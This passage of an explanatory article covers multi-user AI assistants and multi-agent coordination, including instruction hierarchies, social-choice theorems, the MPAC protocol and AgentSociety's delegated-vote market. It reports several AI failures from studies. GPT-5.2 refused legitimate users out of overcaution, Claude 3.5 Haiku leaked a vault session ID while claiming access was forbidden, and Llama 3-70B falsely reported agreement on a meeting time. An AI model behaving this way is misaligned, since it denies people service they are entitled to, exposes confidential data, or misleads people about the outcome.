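| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |
| Llama 3-8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

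Every test had a rule that determined the right answer, so a low score means the model applied the rule badly or did the work badly. Three of the models in the table almost always picked the right requests. GPT-5.2 did much worse because it was too cautious, accepting only about 46 per cent of the requests it should have accepted. A vote among the users would not have corrected this. If five engineers outvoted the chief executive, the assistant would break the firm's rule by following the vote.

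### Why models fail to apply the order

Models carried out requests less accurately when the requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 94.2 to 86.8, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 86 to 62. But the conflicting requests came from different scenarios, which may have been harder. Yang and colleagues checked this with four models by repeating the conflict scenarios with only the highest-ranked users' requests, one user at a time. Qwen3-30B improved from 60.2 to 71.2 and GPT-4o-mini by about six points, so the other users' requests had evidently lowered their accuracy. GPT-5.2 stayed at about 77, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 73.6 to 66.5, so conflicting requests don't explain these two models' lower scores.

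Models can also replace the stated order of authority with their own. In one variant, the person with the most authority usually had a junior title, and the prompt explained that authority came from being in charge of the task. Three of the four models did as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.7 points lower, which suggests that it partly relied on seniority. Firms that put junior staff in charge of some tasks would want to test for this.

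Instructions are even harder to follow correctly when there are many levels of authority. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tested models on 853 tasks with up to 12 such levels, where instructions could come from users, tools and other agents. Even frontier models got about 40 per cent of the tasks right.

A program outside the model could apply the order instead. Yang and colleagues tested a filter that removed all requests except those from the highest-ranked users before the model read them. GPT-4o-mini's score rose by 15.3 points, while Qwen3-30B's fell by 5.2, though that drop could be due to chance. They suggest that a filter can remove context the model needs. Their filter also had a perfect record of who ranked highest, which a real office may lack. Outside checks are easier to justify for confidential data, because a program can release a file only to people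 on a list without understanding a conversation, and a model can't leak a file it never receives.

### More rounds and more people

Confidential information became less safe as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 for withholding secrets in the first round and 91.1 in the tenth. Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 97 to 82 by the fifth round. In one conversation, Haiku refused to open a protected vault, then gave an unauthorised user a session ID from the vault while stating that access was forbidden. GPT-5.2 leaked nothing but failed to serve almost two-fifths of the authorised users.

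The effect of other users on leaks varied by model. When Yang and colleagues left Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone with one person, its privacy score fell by 6.6 points over the conversation, compared with 20.2 when other users were present. GPT-5.2, by contrast, leaked nothing with other users present but leaked in 32 per cent of conversations when it was alone with an attacker. All four models in the comparison served authorised users better one at a time.

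In scheduling, models succeeded less often and took more turns as the number of participants rose from two to 20. Part of the difficulty was keeping track of who had said what. Success rose by 15 to 32 points when a single organiser answered for everyone, with the same calendars and constraints. GPT-5.2, for instance, went from 63.0 to 94.4 when all the availability was known at the start. The absolute scores depend on the simulation, since most fell when a weaker model played the participants.

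In one conversation, Llama 3-70B wrote that everyone had agreed to meet on Wednesday at 10:30, although a required participant had just said he had system maintenance then. Four of the six participants were content with 10:30, so a majority vote would have wrongly chosen the same time. The task was to find a time when all six were free, which a short program can do once everyone has entered their availability in a shared calendar.

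### Users of equal standing

In Muses-Bench, the weights in the formula are part of the test. Three colleagues of equal rank have no such weights, and giving each of them a weight of one doesn't fully solve the problem. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave three models the ratings that two users had assigned to five options. In one case the ratings were:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
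|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second user | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

Adding the two users' ratings favours C, which has a total of 10. A rule that protects the less satisfied user favours D, because its lower rating is 4 and C's is 1. Both rules treat the users equally. When the users left the choice of rule to the model, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus picked C, and Claude Sonnet 5 picked D.

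Du tested 1,200 cases in which the two rules disagreed. When nobody had said who should choose the rule, the models still picked an option 93 to 98 per cent of the time. On randomly generated ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol picked the option with the highest total 95.5 per cent of the time, Qwen 59.2 per cent and Claude 43.9 per cent. On film ratings from real people, GPT-5.6 Sol's figure fell to 55.6 per cent. Repeating the same prompt changed the pick in 8 to 20 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

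When Du told the models which of the two rules to use, they applied it correctly in all 1,500 trials. When users told the models to let them choose, the models almost always explained which option each rule would select and asked which the users preferred. The firm can therefore avoid much of the problem by adding a line to the assistant's instructions, if the users can agree on a rule.

The order of conflicting instructions can also decide which one an assistant follows. In tests with 1,080 scenarios, *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) found that when two conflicting lines appeared in one message, 72 to 95 per cent of the replies that followed either line followed the first. The effect was much weaker when the lines came in separate messages. If the assistant's software pastes the colleagues' requests into one message in alphabetical order, the assistant may follow Ana's requests more often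 than Chloe's without anyone intending it.

### A vote with no winner

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have a free evening in Lisbon and want to spend it together. They can take a boat trip, visit a museum or watch a football match. Their rankings are:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Boat | Museum | Match |
| Ben | Museum | Match | Boat |
| Chloe | Match | Boat | Museum |

Ana and Chloe prefer the boat to the museum. Ana and Ben prefer the museum to the match. Yet Ben and Chloe prefer the match to the boat, even though the boat beats the museum and the museum beats the match. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one. Condorcet, whose jury theorem supports voting on questions of fact, discovered this pattern in 1785.

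If an assistant compares two options and then compares the winner with the third, the result depends entirely on which pair it compares first.

| First comparison | Winner | Second comparison | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat or museum | Boat | Boat or match | Match |
| Museum or match | Museum | Museum or boat | Boat |
| Match or boat | Match | Match or museum | Museum |

The option left out of the first comparison always wins. Whoever sets the order can therefore make any of the three colleagues' first choices win, even though an honest majority decides each vote. If Ana types the questions into the assistant, she can get the boat trip by asking about the museum and the match first. An orchestrator, or a colleague who informally collects everyone's views, has the same influence, even with no formal power and no wish to favour anyone, because some pair has to be compared first.

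Voters can also change the result by voting against their real preferences. Suppose the assistant starts with the boat and the museum. If everyone votes honestly, the match eventually wins, which is Ana's last choice. If Ana instead votes for the museum over the boat, her favourite, the museum wins the first round. It then beats the match with her vote and Ben's, so she gets her second choice.

### Arrow's theorem

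Perhaps another way of combining rankings would avoid the cycle. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that none can do so while meeting a short list of conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives them in their now standard form:

- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule produces a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- *Social ordering.* The result is always a ranking of the options, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
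- *Weak Pareto.* If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the group ranking puts it higher.
- *Non-dictatorship.* No individual's strict preferences always become the group's.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

With more than two options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all five conditions. Pairwise majority voting fails to produce a ranking, as the three colleagues found. The Borda count always produces a ranking but violates independence. With two points for first place and one for second, the colleagues' options tie on three points each. If Ana moves the museum above the boat, the totals become four for the museum, three for the match and two for the boat. The match now ranks above the boat, although nobody has changed their mind about those two.

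Relaxing Arrow's conditions slightly can lead back to vetoes. Suppose a rule only has to keep the group's strict preferences consistent, so ties need not carry over from one pair to the next. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that every such rule that meets Arrow's other conditions has a group of people who can each block a strict preference that goes against their own. If Ana, Ben and Chloe all have this power, the rule ranks one option above another only when all three agree. They don't agree about any pair, so all three options tie.

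Slavkovik points out that collective decisions are still possible despite results like Arrow's theorem, because several imperfect rules are available, though they may choose different options. A system can also collect ratings as well as rankings, as in Du's experiment, to measure how much people care about each option. Arrow deliberately left this information out because he thought the strength of two people's preferences couldn't be meaningfully compared. Adding up ratings assumes that one person's 7 means the same as another's, and it lets people gain by exaggerating. In Du's example, the first user could raise the rating for D from 4 to 10, and D would win by 14 points to 10.

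### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

In the 1970s, Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that the temptation to misreport arises under a wide range of voting rules. Their theorem covers any rule that picks one winner from people's rankings without using chance, accepts every possible combination of rankings, and allows each of at least three options to win under some combination. If such a rule is strategy-proof, meaning that nobody can ever gain by submitting a false ranking, then one person is a dictator whose favourite among the possible winners always wins.

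A designer who wants three or more possible winners and no dictator therefore has to accept that someone will sometimes gain by lying. The theorem doesn't cover how often this happens or whether the person will notice. Ana could plan her false vote only because she knew how the others would vote. An assistant that collects the rankings privately makes such planning harder.

The colleagues also have simpler options. If they have three free evenings, each can choose the plan for one. If they have only one, they can draw lots for who chooses, and the winner then has no reason to name anything but a true favourite. The theorem allows this because the rule uses chance. The other two may dislike the choice, but for an evening out that may be acceptable if it saves them from designing a voting system.

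### One scale and the median

A better solution exists when the options lie on a single scale. Suppose the assistant controls the heating in an apartment that the three colleagues share. Ana wants 18 degrees, Ben 21 and Chloe 24, and each likes a temperature less the further it is from their ideal. Economists call these preferences *single-peaked*.

The assistant could set the heating to the mean of the three requests, which is 21 degrees. But if Chloe, who wants 24, asks for 30, the mean rises to 23. If she asks for 33, she gets exactly 24. Ana then has a reason to ask for a temperature far lower than she wants, and the requests soon become a poor guide to what anyone wants.

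The assistant could instead use the *median*, the middle request. This is also 21, and it stays at 21 if Chloe claims 30 or 33. She can only change it by asking for less than 21, which would make the apartment even colder. Ana can only change it by asking for more than 21, which would make the apartment warmer. Ben already has the temperature he wants. Nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others request, so the median is strategy-proof without a dictator. This doesn't contradict Gibbard and Satterthwaite, because the rule no longer has to work for every possible ranking.

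Choosing the median also prevents the coordinator from influencing the result through the order of votes. Ana and Ben prefer 21 degrees to 24, and Ben and Chloe prefer it to 18, so 21 wins whichever pair the assistant compares first. The economist Duncan Black showed that single-peaked preferences rule out majority cycles. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, observes that no ordering of the options makes the preferences in Condorcet's cycle single-peaked. When three options are placed on a line, nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last. In the free evening example, the boat, the museum and the match are each someone's last choice, so none of them can be in the middle.

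The assistant can use the same method for a budget, a departure time or the length of a meeting, but not for choices that differ in several ways at once, such as a cheap hotel far from the office and an expensive one nearby. The method also ignores how strongly people feel. Chloe may be miserable at 21 degrees while the others would hardly notice 23. Payments might then give them a reason to report their feelings truthfully. And the median leaves out anyone who doesn't send a request, such as a guest who doesn't use the assistant.

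### Four tutors and four voting rules

A tutoring experiment shows how much the voting rule can matter when agents share a broad goal but have different priorities. Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Voting Protocols as Coordination Mechanisms for Role-Constrained Multi-Agent Tutoring Systems*, gave four agents different roles. One broke problems into steps, one corrected misconceptions, one encouraged the student, and one asked the student to reflect on their own thinking. Each agent proposed a reply. The agents then reviewed the proposals without knowing who wrote them, revised their own, and voted on which to send.

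Qiu and Gill compared four voting rules. In simple voting, each agent picks one proposal. In ranked voting, agents rank the proposals and a Borda count decides the winner. In cumulative voting, each agent divides 25 points among the proposals. In approval voting, each agent marks every proposal it finds acceptable. The experiment also included a single general tutor as a fifth condition. Each condition covered 40 tasks with six kinds of simulated student, for a total of 1,200 conversations. The table shows how often the leading proposal changed between a trial vote and the final one, how often the system needed a fixed tie-break, and how many times each role won.

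| Rule | Leader changed | Tie-break | Steps | Misconceptions | Encouragement | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 70% | 10% | 61 | 42 | 30 | 89 |
| Ranked | 59% | 5% | 77 | 70 | 33 | 43 |
| Cumulative | 56% | 3% | 54 | 42 | 27 | 113 |
| Approval | 64% | 14% | 69 | 56 | 39 | 70 |

The agent that encourages reflection won 48 per cent of the time under cumulative voting but only 19 per cent under ranked voting. A school that chose between these rules for technical reasons would also be choosing a style of teaching. The comparison is imperfect because each rule produced its own conversations and the agents were not voting on identical proposals.

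Qiu and Gill attribute the changes of leader between the trial vote and the final vote to the agents' review and revision of the proposals, but some of the changes may be noise. Under simple voting, the leader changed 70 per cent of the time. If the two votes were independent and each role won as often as the table shows, the leader would change about 71 per cent of the time. Under cumulative voting, the leader changed less often than chance would predict, at 56 per cent compared with 67.

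The experiment doesn't establish which rule teaches best. On science questions, the simulated students' scores (out of 1) rose by 0.04 to 0.10 under the voting rules and fell by 0.04 with the single tutor. On programming tasks, 83 per cent of the single tutor's students finished with working code, compared with 72 to 84 per cent under the voting rules. Qiu and Gill treat these differences as descriptive because the groups were small, and language models played both the students and the judge.

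When repeated votes ended in a tie, the system used a fixed ranking of roles, with the agent that breaks problems into steps at the top. The school owns all four agents, so it could use a ranking like this from the start, or tell a single tutor when to correct a mistake and when to offer encouragement. Voting would be justified only if it helped students learn more than these simpler options do.

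### Two owners and one code repository

The firm owns the travel assistant, so it can impose a rule if Ana and Chloe fail to agree on one. When agents have separate owners, nobody above those owners can do this. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) describes two engineers, Alice and Bob, whose coding agents can edit the same repository. Alice's agent needs to change two files to fix a security fault in how the program checks expired logins. Bob's agent needs to change the same two files and a third to remove duplicated code. If both agents start work, one may overwrite the other's changes, or the combined code may look correct but fail.

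Qian and colleagues argue that independent principals have only three ways to settle such a dispute: reach an agreement, follow an arbitration rule they adopted earlier, or go to an arbiter they both accept. The owners may still reach an agreement after the dispute has begun. If they can't, they need a rule or an arbiter already in place, because each can now see which rule or arbiter would favour its side. Ana, Ben and Chloe would have the same trouble agreeing on an order of comparisons once they knew one another's rankings.

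MPAC, short for Multi-Principal Agent Coordination Protocol, gives the agents a fixed procedure for such disputes. Each agent first registers with a coordinator, a program that receives all the messages and puts them in order. Before changing anything, the agent declares its goal, the files it expects to change, the task's priority and when the declaration expires. The coordinator compares the file lists. When it finds that Alice's and Bob's agents both plan to change the two login files, it sends them a conflict report. Each agent can accept the report or dispute it and explain its position.

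If the two sides don't settle the conflict within a time limit, the coordinator freezes the disputed files and rejects further changes. It checks the files themselves rather than the declared plans, so an agent can't avoid the freeze by leaving its plan out of a message. Either side can also escalate the conflict to a designated arbiter, who may be a person. The arbiter's resolution ends the freeze and records who made the decision. The coordinator rejects resolutions from anyone without the authority to make them, and no agent can appoint itself arbiter.

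In a trial with agents running on Claude, the conflict never led to a freeze. Alice's agent said that a security fix should come first, and Bob's agreed. After Alice's agent made its changes, Bob's submitted work based on the old version of the files, so the coordinator rejected it. Bob's agent then fetched the new version, redid its work and succeeded. The two agents used the same model, so their quick agreement is weak evidence of how agents from different companies would behave.

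### What the protocol leaves to the owners

MPAC can enforce an arbitration rule, but the owners have to supply it. If they haven't agreed who holds which role, every participant joins as an ordinary contributor, who can't impose a resolution. In another trial, Qian and colleagues used a third Claude agent as the arbiter. Two owners who do this still need to tell the arbiter whether to favour urgent work, work that started first or the smallest total delay. If they don't, different models can make that choice differently, as Du's experiment showed.

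The freeze also favors whichever owner prefers the existing code. If Bob is happy with the files as they are and Alice wants to change them, the freeze works like a veto for Bob for as long as the dispute lasts. The owners could limit this by agreeing on a short deadline for the arbiter and an exception for urgent security fixes. But an agent can call any fix urgent, so someone would have to check that it is.

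The owners must also trust whoever runs the coordinator. The protocol assumes that the coordinator behaves correctly, but in one trial by Qian and colleagues it was on one participant's side of the connection. This may be fine for two friendly engineers but would probably bother two companies in a dispute, since the coordinator decides which message arrived first and whether a change is valid.

### What the speed test measured

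To measure how much time MPAC saves, Qian and colleagues had three Claude agents review a proposed code change that affected three parts of a program. In the traditional arrangement, the agents worked one after another, waited for clarifications and dealt with conflicts afterwards. With MPAC, they declared their plans first and then worked at the same time. The total time fell from 131.76 seconds to 27.38 seconds.

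| | One after another | With MPAC |
|---|---|---|
| Time from start to finish | 131.76 s | 27.38 s |
| Time spent thinking, all agents | 63.11 s | 57.13 s |
| Time lost to coordination, all agents | 68.65 s | 3.02 s |

The agents spent about as long thinking in both arrangements, so the saving came from shorter waits and from working in parallel. Agents can work in parallel without MPAC. Even with no coordination delays, three agents taking turns would have needed 63 seconds. A fairer comparison would have let the agents work in parallel on separate copies of the code and merge the results. Some of them might then have had to redo their work, but we don't know how long that would have taken.

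The figures come from a single run of each arrangement, and Qian and colleagues present them as a sign that large time savings are possible, not as an estimate of their usual size. The test measured only time, so a coordinator that always sided with Alice could have done just as well. It didn't measure the quality of the reviews or whether the owners considered the outcome fair.

### When ordinary version control is enough

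Programmers already share repositories using *version control* systems such as Git. Each person works on a separate copy and later merges it with the main version. The system combines changes to different parts of a file automatically and reports a conflict when two people have changed the same lines. It also keeps earlier versions, so a bad change is usually easy to undo. Most projects have a maintainer who decides which changes to accept.

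Git finds an overlap only after the work is done, whereas MPAC can find it beforehand. How much an early warning is worth depends on how often overlaps occur and how much work they waste. Let *p* be the chance that a task overlaps with another, *r* the time needed to redo the work, *w* the time needed to settle a conflict that the agents have found in advance, and *d* the time needed to declare each task. The warning saves time on average when

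p(r − w) > d.

Suppose one task in 20 overlaps with another, redoing it takes two minutes, and settling the conflict in advance takes 30 seconds. Early warning then saves an average of 4.5 seconds per task, which hardly justifies setting up and running a coordinator. If instead three tasks in ten overlap, redoing one takes an hour, and settling a conflict takes five minutes, early warning saves an average of 16.5 minutes per task. Declaring work in advance is therefore worthwhile for long, expensive tasks, but often unnecessary for agents that work quickly on small changes.

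Early detection in MPAC also misses some conflicts because it compares lists of files. If Alice's agent changes what a function does while Bob's agent uses that function in a different file, MPAC won't flag a conflict, and Git may merge the two changes without flagging one either. Automated tests of the combined program can catch such faults under either system if a test covers them.

Authority is a separate matter from accuracy and speed, and the example of Alice and Bob is weaker on this point than it looks. Qian and colleagues describe them as members of the same software team, and a team normally has a leader. If she can decide which changes enter the main version, the two engineers have a common superior. They can let their agents work on separate copies and bring the occasional dispute to her. A list of who is working on what would give them most of the benefit of declaring intent.

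Two companies that jointly own a repository may have no such person, because neither will let the other's employee decide. They need an agreed arbiter or arbitration rule, whether their agents communicate through MPAC or their engineers communicate by email. They would need it less often if each company had the final say over its own files. Then only the files both companies depend on, such as the one that defines how their programs exchange data, would need approval from both sides, and an arbiter if they can't agree.

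## Agents from competing suppliers: delegated votes, payments and duplicate identities

Suppose the travel firm closes its own ground-transport agent and buys the service from outside suppliers. Each supplier profits when the firm picks its agent, and each knows better than the firm what a job costs and how often its agent does the job correctly. If a router relies on the suppliers' own estimates, each supplier has a reason to exaggerate its agent's quality, and the router will send work to whichever supplier exaggerates most. The firm needs a rule that makes honest reporting more profitable for suppliers than exaggeration.

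### A procurement auction

Three suppliers can arrange the same airport transfer, at costs of €3, €5 and €8 that only they know. The firm asks for sealed bids, gives the job to the lowest bidder and pays that bidder the second-lowest bid. If all three bid their costs, the €3 supplier wins, receives €5 and makes a profit of €2.

No supplier can do better than by bidding its true cost. Let *c* be a supplier's cost and *m* the lowest bid among its rivals. A supplier that wins is paid *m* and earns *m* − *c*, so its own bid affects only whether it wins. It wants to win when *m* is above *c* and lose when *m* is below *c*, and bidding exactly *c* achieves both. If the €3 supplier bids €4, it still receives €5. If it bids €6, it loses the job and the €2 profit. If the €5 supplier bids €2 to get the job, it receives €3 and loses €2. The economist William Vickrey analysed auctions of this kind in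 1961. The result assumes that suppliers don't collude, since the €5 supplier could agree to bid €8 and raise the winner's payment to €8.

Software agents have bid for tasks since at least 1980, when Reid Smith published the Contract Net protocol. A manager agent announces a task, other agents bid by describing how well they could do it, and the manager awards a contract. The contractor can then subcontract part of the work in the same way. The agents belonged to one system and had no incentive to misreport their abilities, so the protocol did not need payments to keep bids honest.

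The simple auction compares only prices, so the firm can end up choosing the €3 supplier even if it often sends the car to the wrong terminal. The auction also sells one job at a time, but a trip may need a chain of suppliers whose systems can pass information to one another.

### Votes and payments in AgentSociety

In *AgentSociety*, Kesari and Kesari (2026) propose a market for agents from competing providers. The market deals with both quality and chains of tasks, and uses delegated votes instead of bids. An agent's competence at a type of task is a number between 0 and 1, hidden from the other agents. Each agent can send private signals about its competence to its neighbours, the agents it is linked to.

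When a user makes a request, one agent splits it into an ordered series of tasks and broadcasts them to the others. Every agent that can do a task has one vote. It can keep the vote to offer to do the work itself, or pass it, along with any votes it has received, to a neighbour that does the same kind of task. Each agent also reports its competence and its links to other agents. These reports go to a ledger, a trusted program whose rules are shared with all the agents. The ledger traces each vote to the agent that finally keeps it. If the request has several tasks, the ledger uses the reported links to connect agents for each task to agents for the next, and picks the unbroken chain with the most votes.

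The ledger pays only *critical* agents, meaning those that would still have been on the winning chain if they had kept the votes that reached them. Take the critical agents for one task in the order in which the votes travelled, and let r_i be the competence that agent *i* reported. Its payment is

f(r_i) − f(r_{i−1}),

where *f* rises with competence and nothing is subtracted for the first agent. The agent that does the work also receives a base cost. When the payments are added up, all the middle terms cancel, so the user pays the base cost plus *f* of the final agent's competence, however many intermediaries there are.

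The smallest network in Kesari and Kesari's tests has three agents in a line, with competences of 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B in the middle and 0.5 for C. Suppose C tells B 0.50 and A tells B 0.52. B passes its vote to A and tells C 0.51, so C passes its vote to B. All three votes reach A, which does the work. B may report 0.52 as its own competence because it can deliver that much by passing the job on. C is not critical, since it would have lost by one vote to two if it had voted for itself. B is critical, since it would have won with its own vote and C's. If *f* equals the reported competence, B receives 0.52, and A receives 0.08 plus its base cost. B is the least competent agent but earns the most above cost because it sits between the other two.

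Agents therefore have a reason to signal only as much competence as they need to win. In one of Kesari and Kesari's simulations, an agent with a competence of 0.9 attracted two votes when it signalled 0.6, and lost. At 0.7 it attracted four votes, won and earned 0.2. At 0.8 it attracted nine votes but earned only 0.1, because the intermediaries could report more. The ledger fines agents for declaring links that don't work and for reporting more competence than they have or their neighbours have signalled, but not for what they signal to their neighbours.

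### Why an agent would pass on its vote

Kesari and Kesari prove that an agent that passes its vote to a neighbour it believes to be more competent does at least as well as if it had kept the vote, whatever the other agents do. In their theorem, the neighbour has signalled a competence higher than the agent's own.

In the proof, an agent that reports its true competence earns the same whether or not it delegates, and an agent that reports less earns less. An agent can safely report more than its true competence only if it delegates to a neighbour that has signalled more, and then its payment rises. An agent that is not critical earns nothing either way, so for many agents the theorem shows only that delegating does no harm and gives them no reason to do it.

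The theorem assumes that all agents are rational, that the fines are large enough to deter any report that would trigger them, and that a critical agent stays on the winning chain whichever choice it makes. It also relies on signals that the agent cannot check. Suppose A tells B that its competence is 0.7 when it is really 0.6. B passes on its vote and reports 0.7. Under the ledger's rules, B's report is safe from a fine only if A's competence really is 0.7, so B can be fined for A's exaggeration. B may learn from its payments to distrust A, but only after losing money.

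### How language models played it

To test whether language models would follow these incentives, Kesari and Kesari put one at a time into networks of three to seven agents, where the other agents were programs that always made their best response. GPT-5-mini made the same delegation choice as a best-responding program 81 per cent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 72 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 65 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini did so 46 to 47 per cent of the time and earned no payments. Llama often kept its vote when it should have delegated it. The stronger models earned payments but revealed too much competence in the larger networks.

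These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might play better. But every other agent in the test played perfectly, which would not happen in a market of real agents, and the theorems' guarantees hold only when agents respond rationally.

### Did the votes improve the results?

Kesari and Kesari also measured how well the mechanism assigned benchmark questions to models. The table compares the mechanism with the best single model and with an *oracle* that sends each task to the best model for its subject. The last row covers requests made up of four tasks.

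| Benchmark | Best single model | AgentSociety | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, academic questions | 75.7% | 77.5% | 78.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2, reasoning | 57.1% | 65.5% | 65.7% |
| SWE-bench, stronger models | 70.2% | 73.4% | 73.8% |
| SWE-bench, weaker models | 50.8% | 56.4% | 58.7% |
| Four-task requests | 62.9% | 70.0% | 71.8% |

The gains over a single model are real but mostly modest. The SWE-bench scores are consistent with a test of 252 tasks, so the 3.2-point gain with stronger models would amount to eight tasks. Kesari and Kesari could not use frontier models because these ranked in almost the same order in every subject, so any method of assigning questions to them could gain little.

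The comparison does not include an ordinary router. For the three single-task benchmarks, Kesari and Kesari estimated each model's competence in each subject from about 30 per cent of the data. A router could have used the same estimates to pick the highest-scoring model for each subject, without votes, signals or payments. It would probably have done at least as well, because it could reach every model, while AgentSociety sometimes missed the best one for lack of a suitable link. Kesari and Kesari also used information that suppliers are supposed to hide, and a buyer who can measure competence this way does not need to ask the agents about it.

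The mechanism also adds two calls to each agent for every task, one about delegation and one about signals. The two calls together use about 2,700 tokens on average, according to Kesari and Kesari, so a network of 30 agents uses about 80,000 tokens to decide who should do one task.

### Could the ledger run an auction instead?

AgentSociety already depends on a trusted ledger that receives input from every capable agent, picks a winner, makes payments and collects fines. To fine agents for false reports, the ledger also needs data on the competence they achieved. With that data and those powers, it could run an auction that takes quality into account.

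Suppose a successful airport transfer is worth €20 to the firm. The €3 supplier succeeds 50 per cent of the time, the €5 supplier 90 per cent and the €8 supplier 95 per cent. Their expected values, net of cost, are €7, €13 and €11. In the simple auction, the €3 supplier would win at a price of €5, leaving the firm with an expected gain of €5. In an alternative auction, the suppliers report both their cost and their success rate, and the one with the highest net value wins. The firm pays the winner €20 for a success and nothing for a failure, minus the runner-up's net value of €11 in both cases. The €5 supplier therefore receives €9 if it succeeds and owes €11 if it fails, which averages to a payment of €7. After costs, its average profit is €2, and the firm's average gain is €11.

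If the €3 supplier claims that it never fails, it wins with a reported net value of €17. The runner-up is now worth €13, so the winner receives €7 half the time and owes €13 half the time. After its own €3 cost, it loses €6 on average. Honest reports are again best because a supplier's report affects only whether it wins. The firm has to recognise a failed transfer and collect the fine, perhaps from a deposit, but AgentSociety's ledger also requires judging results and collecting fines.

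Payments are harder to set when a job needs a chain of tasks. The ledger could choose the cheapest workable chain and pay each supplier the cost of the cheapest chain without it, minus the cost of the other suppliers in the winning chain. Suppose a hotel supplier and a transport supplier can do their parts for €1 each, and the only alternative chain costs €10. Each then receives 10 − 1 = €9, so the firm pays €18 for work it could have bought elsewhere for €10. AgentSociety's total payment depends only on the competence of the agents that do the work, which protects the user from this kind of overpayment. But it treats the base cost as known, so it does not identify the cheapest supplier.

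AgentSociety broadcasts the request to every agent. Delegation would have a clearer purpose if the ledger could not reach every supplier, because paying intermediaries would give agents a reason to tell others about a job. The simulated agents also raised their reports by only 0.02 a round, so it could take many rounds for the best agent to win, whereas an auction can find that agent in one round. For a single job whose result the firm can check, the auction is simpler.

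### When delegation does worse than a direct vote

In AgentSociety, agents vote to choose which one does a job, so giving every vote to the best agent does no harm. If the suppliers' agents vote on a question of fact, such as whether the metro will run, concentrating the votes can make the answer less accurate even if no agent lies.

Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2018), in *Liquid Democracy*, studied votes on questions with one right and one wrong answer. They assumed that voters delegate only to neighbours who are right more often than themselves. In one example, a central voter is right 80 per cent of the time, and the others, who know only the central voter, are right two-thirds of the time. If they all delegate, the decision is right 80 per cent of the time. A direct majority vote does equally well with three voters, but it is right 89.6 per cent of the time with 11 and more than 99.9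 per cent with 101. Each voter who delegates passes the vote to someone who is right more often, but the group loses the independent judgments that make a large majority reliable.

The problem extends beyond that network. Kahng and colleagues call a delegation rule *local* if each voter decides using only its own neighbourhood and knowledge of which neighbours are more competent. They show that no local rule can both raise accuracy by some fixed amount in at least some large networks and ensure that, in every network, any loss compared with direct voting shrinks to zero as the number of voters grows.

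A delegation rule is useful only if it sometimes makes a voter delegate, for example when *k* of its *m* neighbours are more competent. Kahng and colleagues construct a large network in which many voters are in this position and all have the same *k* experts as neighbours. They choose the other voters so that a direct vote is almost certainly right, but by a margin smaller than the number of votes delegated to the experts. If each expert is right with probability *p*, all of them are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k, which makes the decision wrong too. With two experts who are each right 80 per cent of the time, delegation leads to a wrong decision 4 per cent of the time, however many people vote. A voter cannot tell from its own neighbourhood how many others have chosen the same expert. This is a worst-case result, so it is compatible with the small gain that delegation brought among samples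 of one model.

A central program can avoid the problem by capping the votes any delegate receives. Kahng and colleagues prove that a suitable cap gives both properties, provided no voter is almost always right or almost always wrong. The cap must grow more slowly than the square root of the logarithm of the number of voters. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) points out that each delegate could then hold only a handful of votes, even among millions of voters.

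### Replies to the impossibility result

*In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) argues that delegation usually spreads out more than this. In its model, any voter may delegate to any other, partly at random, and voters' competences come from a continuous distribution. In one version, each voter delegates with a fixed probability to a random voter who is more competent. In another, less competent voters are more likely to delegate but choose delegates without regard to competence, so average competence improves because the weakest voters drop out. In a third, everyone is equally likely to delegate and somewhat more likely to choose a competent delegate. In all three, even the largest delegate holds only a small share of the votes, average competence rises, and delegation has probabilistic versions of both properties.

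The two results differ mainly in whether many voters are drawn to the same few delegates. Der Spiegel reported that a linguistics professor in the German Pirate Party had received so many delegated votes on its online platform that his "vote was like a decree". Agents from different suppliers might concentrate their votes even more than people did, because they can all read the same public leaderboard and delegate to the top agent. Halpern and colleagues' assumption that voters choose delegates randomly would describe such a market poorly.

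Delegating to voters who are more accurate on average can also make a group's decisions worse, because those voters may tend to be wrong on the same occasions. Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Liquid democracy under vote correlation*, study votes in which people choose delegates before a public report appears. Suppose most voters are right 60 per cent of the time whatever the report contains. A smaller but still large group is right 95 per cent of the time after an accurate report and 35 per cent after a misleading one. If the two kinds of report are equally likely, the smaller group is right 65 per cent of the time on average, so delegating to it looks sensible. But a large direct vote is almost always right after either report, provided the steadier voters are numerous enough. If they all delegate to the smaller group, the result is almost always wrong after a misleading report,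 and so wrong about half the time overall.

Gilbert and colleagues' most cautious remedy is to delegate only to voters who are better in both situations. This restores the guarantees of the simpler model, but it may leave hardly anyone to delegate to. Every voter also needs reliable labels showing who is better in which situation, which they suggest a reputation or certification system could supply. In a market of competing suppliers, such a system would have to resist the same false claims that made the router unreliable.

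### Eight agents with one owner

So far each agent has represented a separate supplier, but in an open market one supplier can register many agents. For example, three suppliers might register ten agents, with eight belonging to one supplier and one to each of the others. The largest supplier would hold 80 per cent of the votes if each agent had one vote, but a third if each supplier had one vote.

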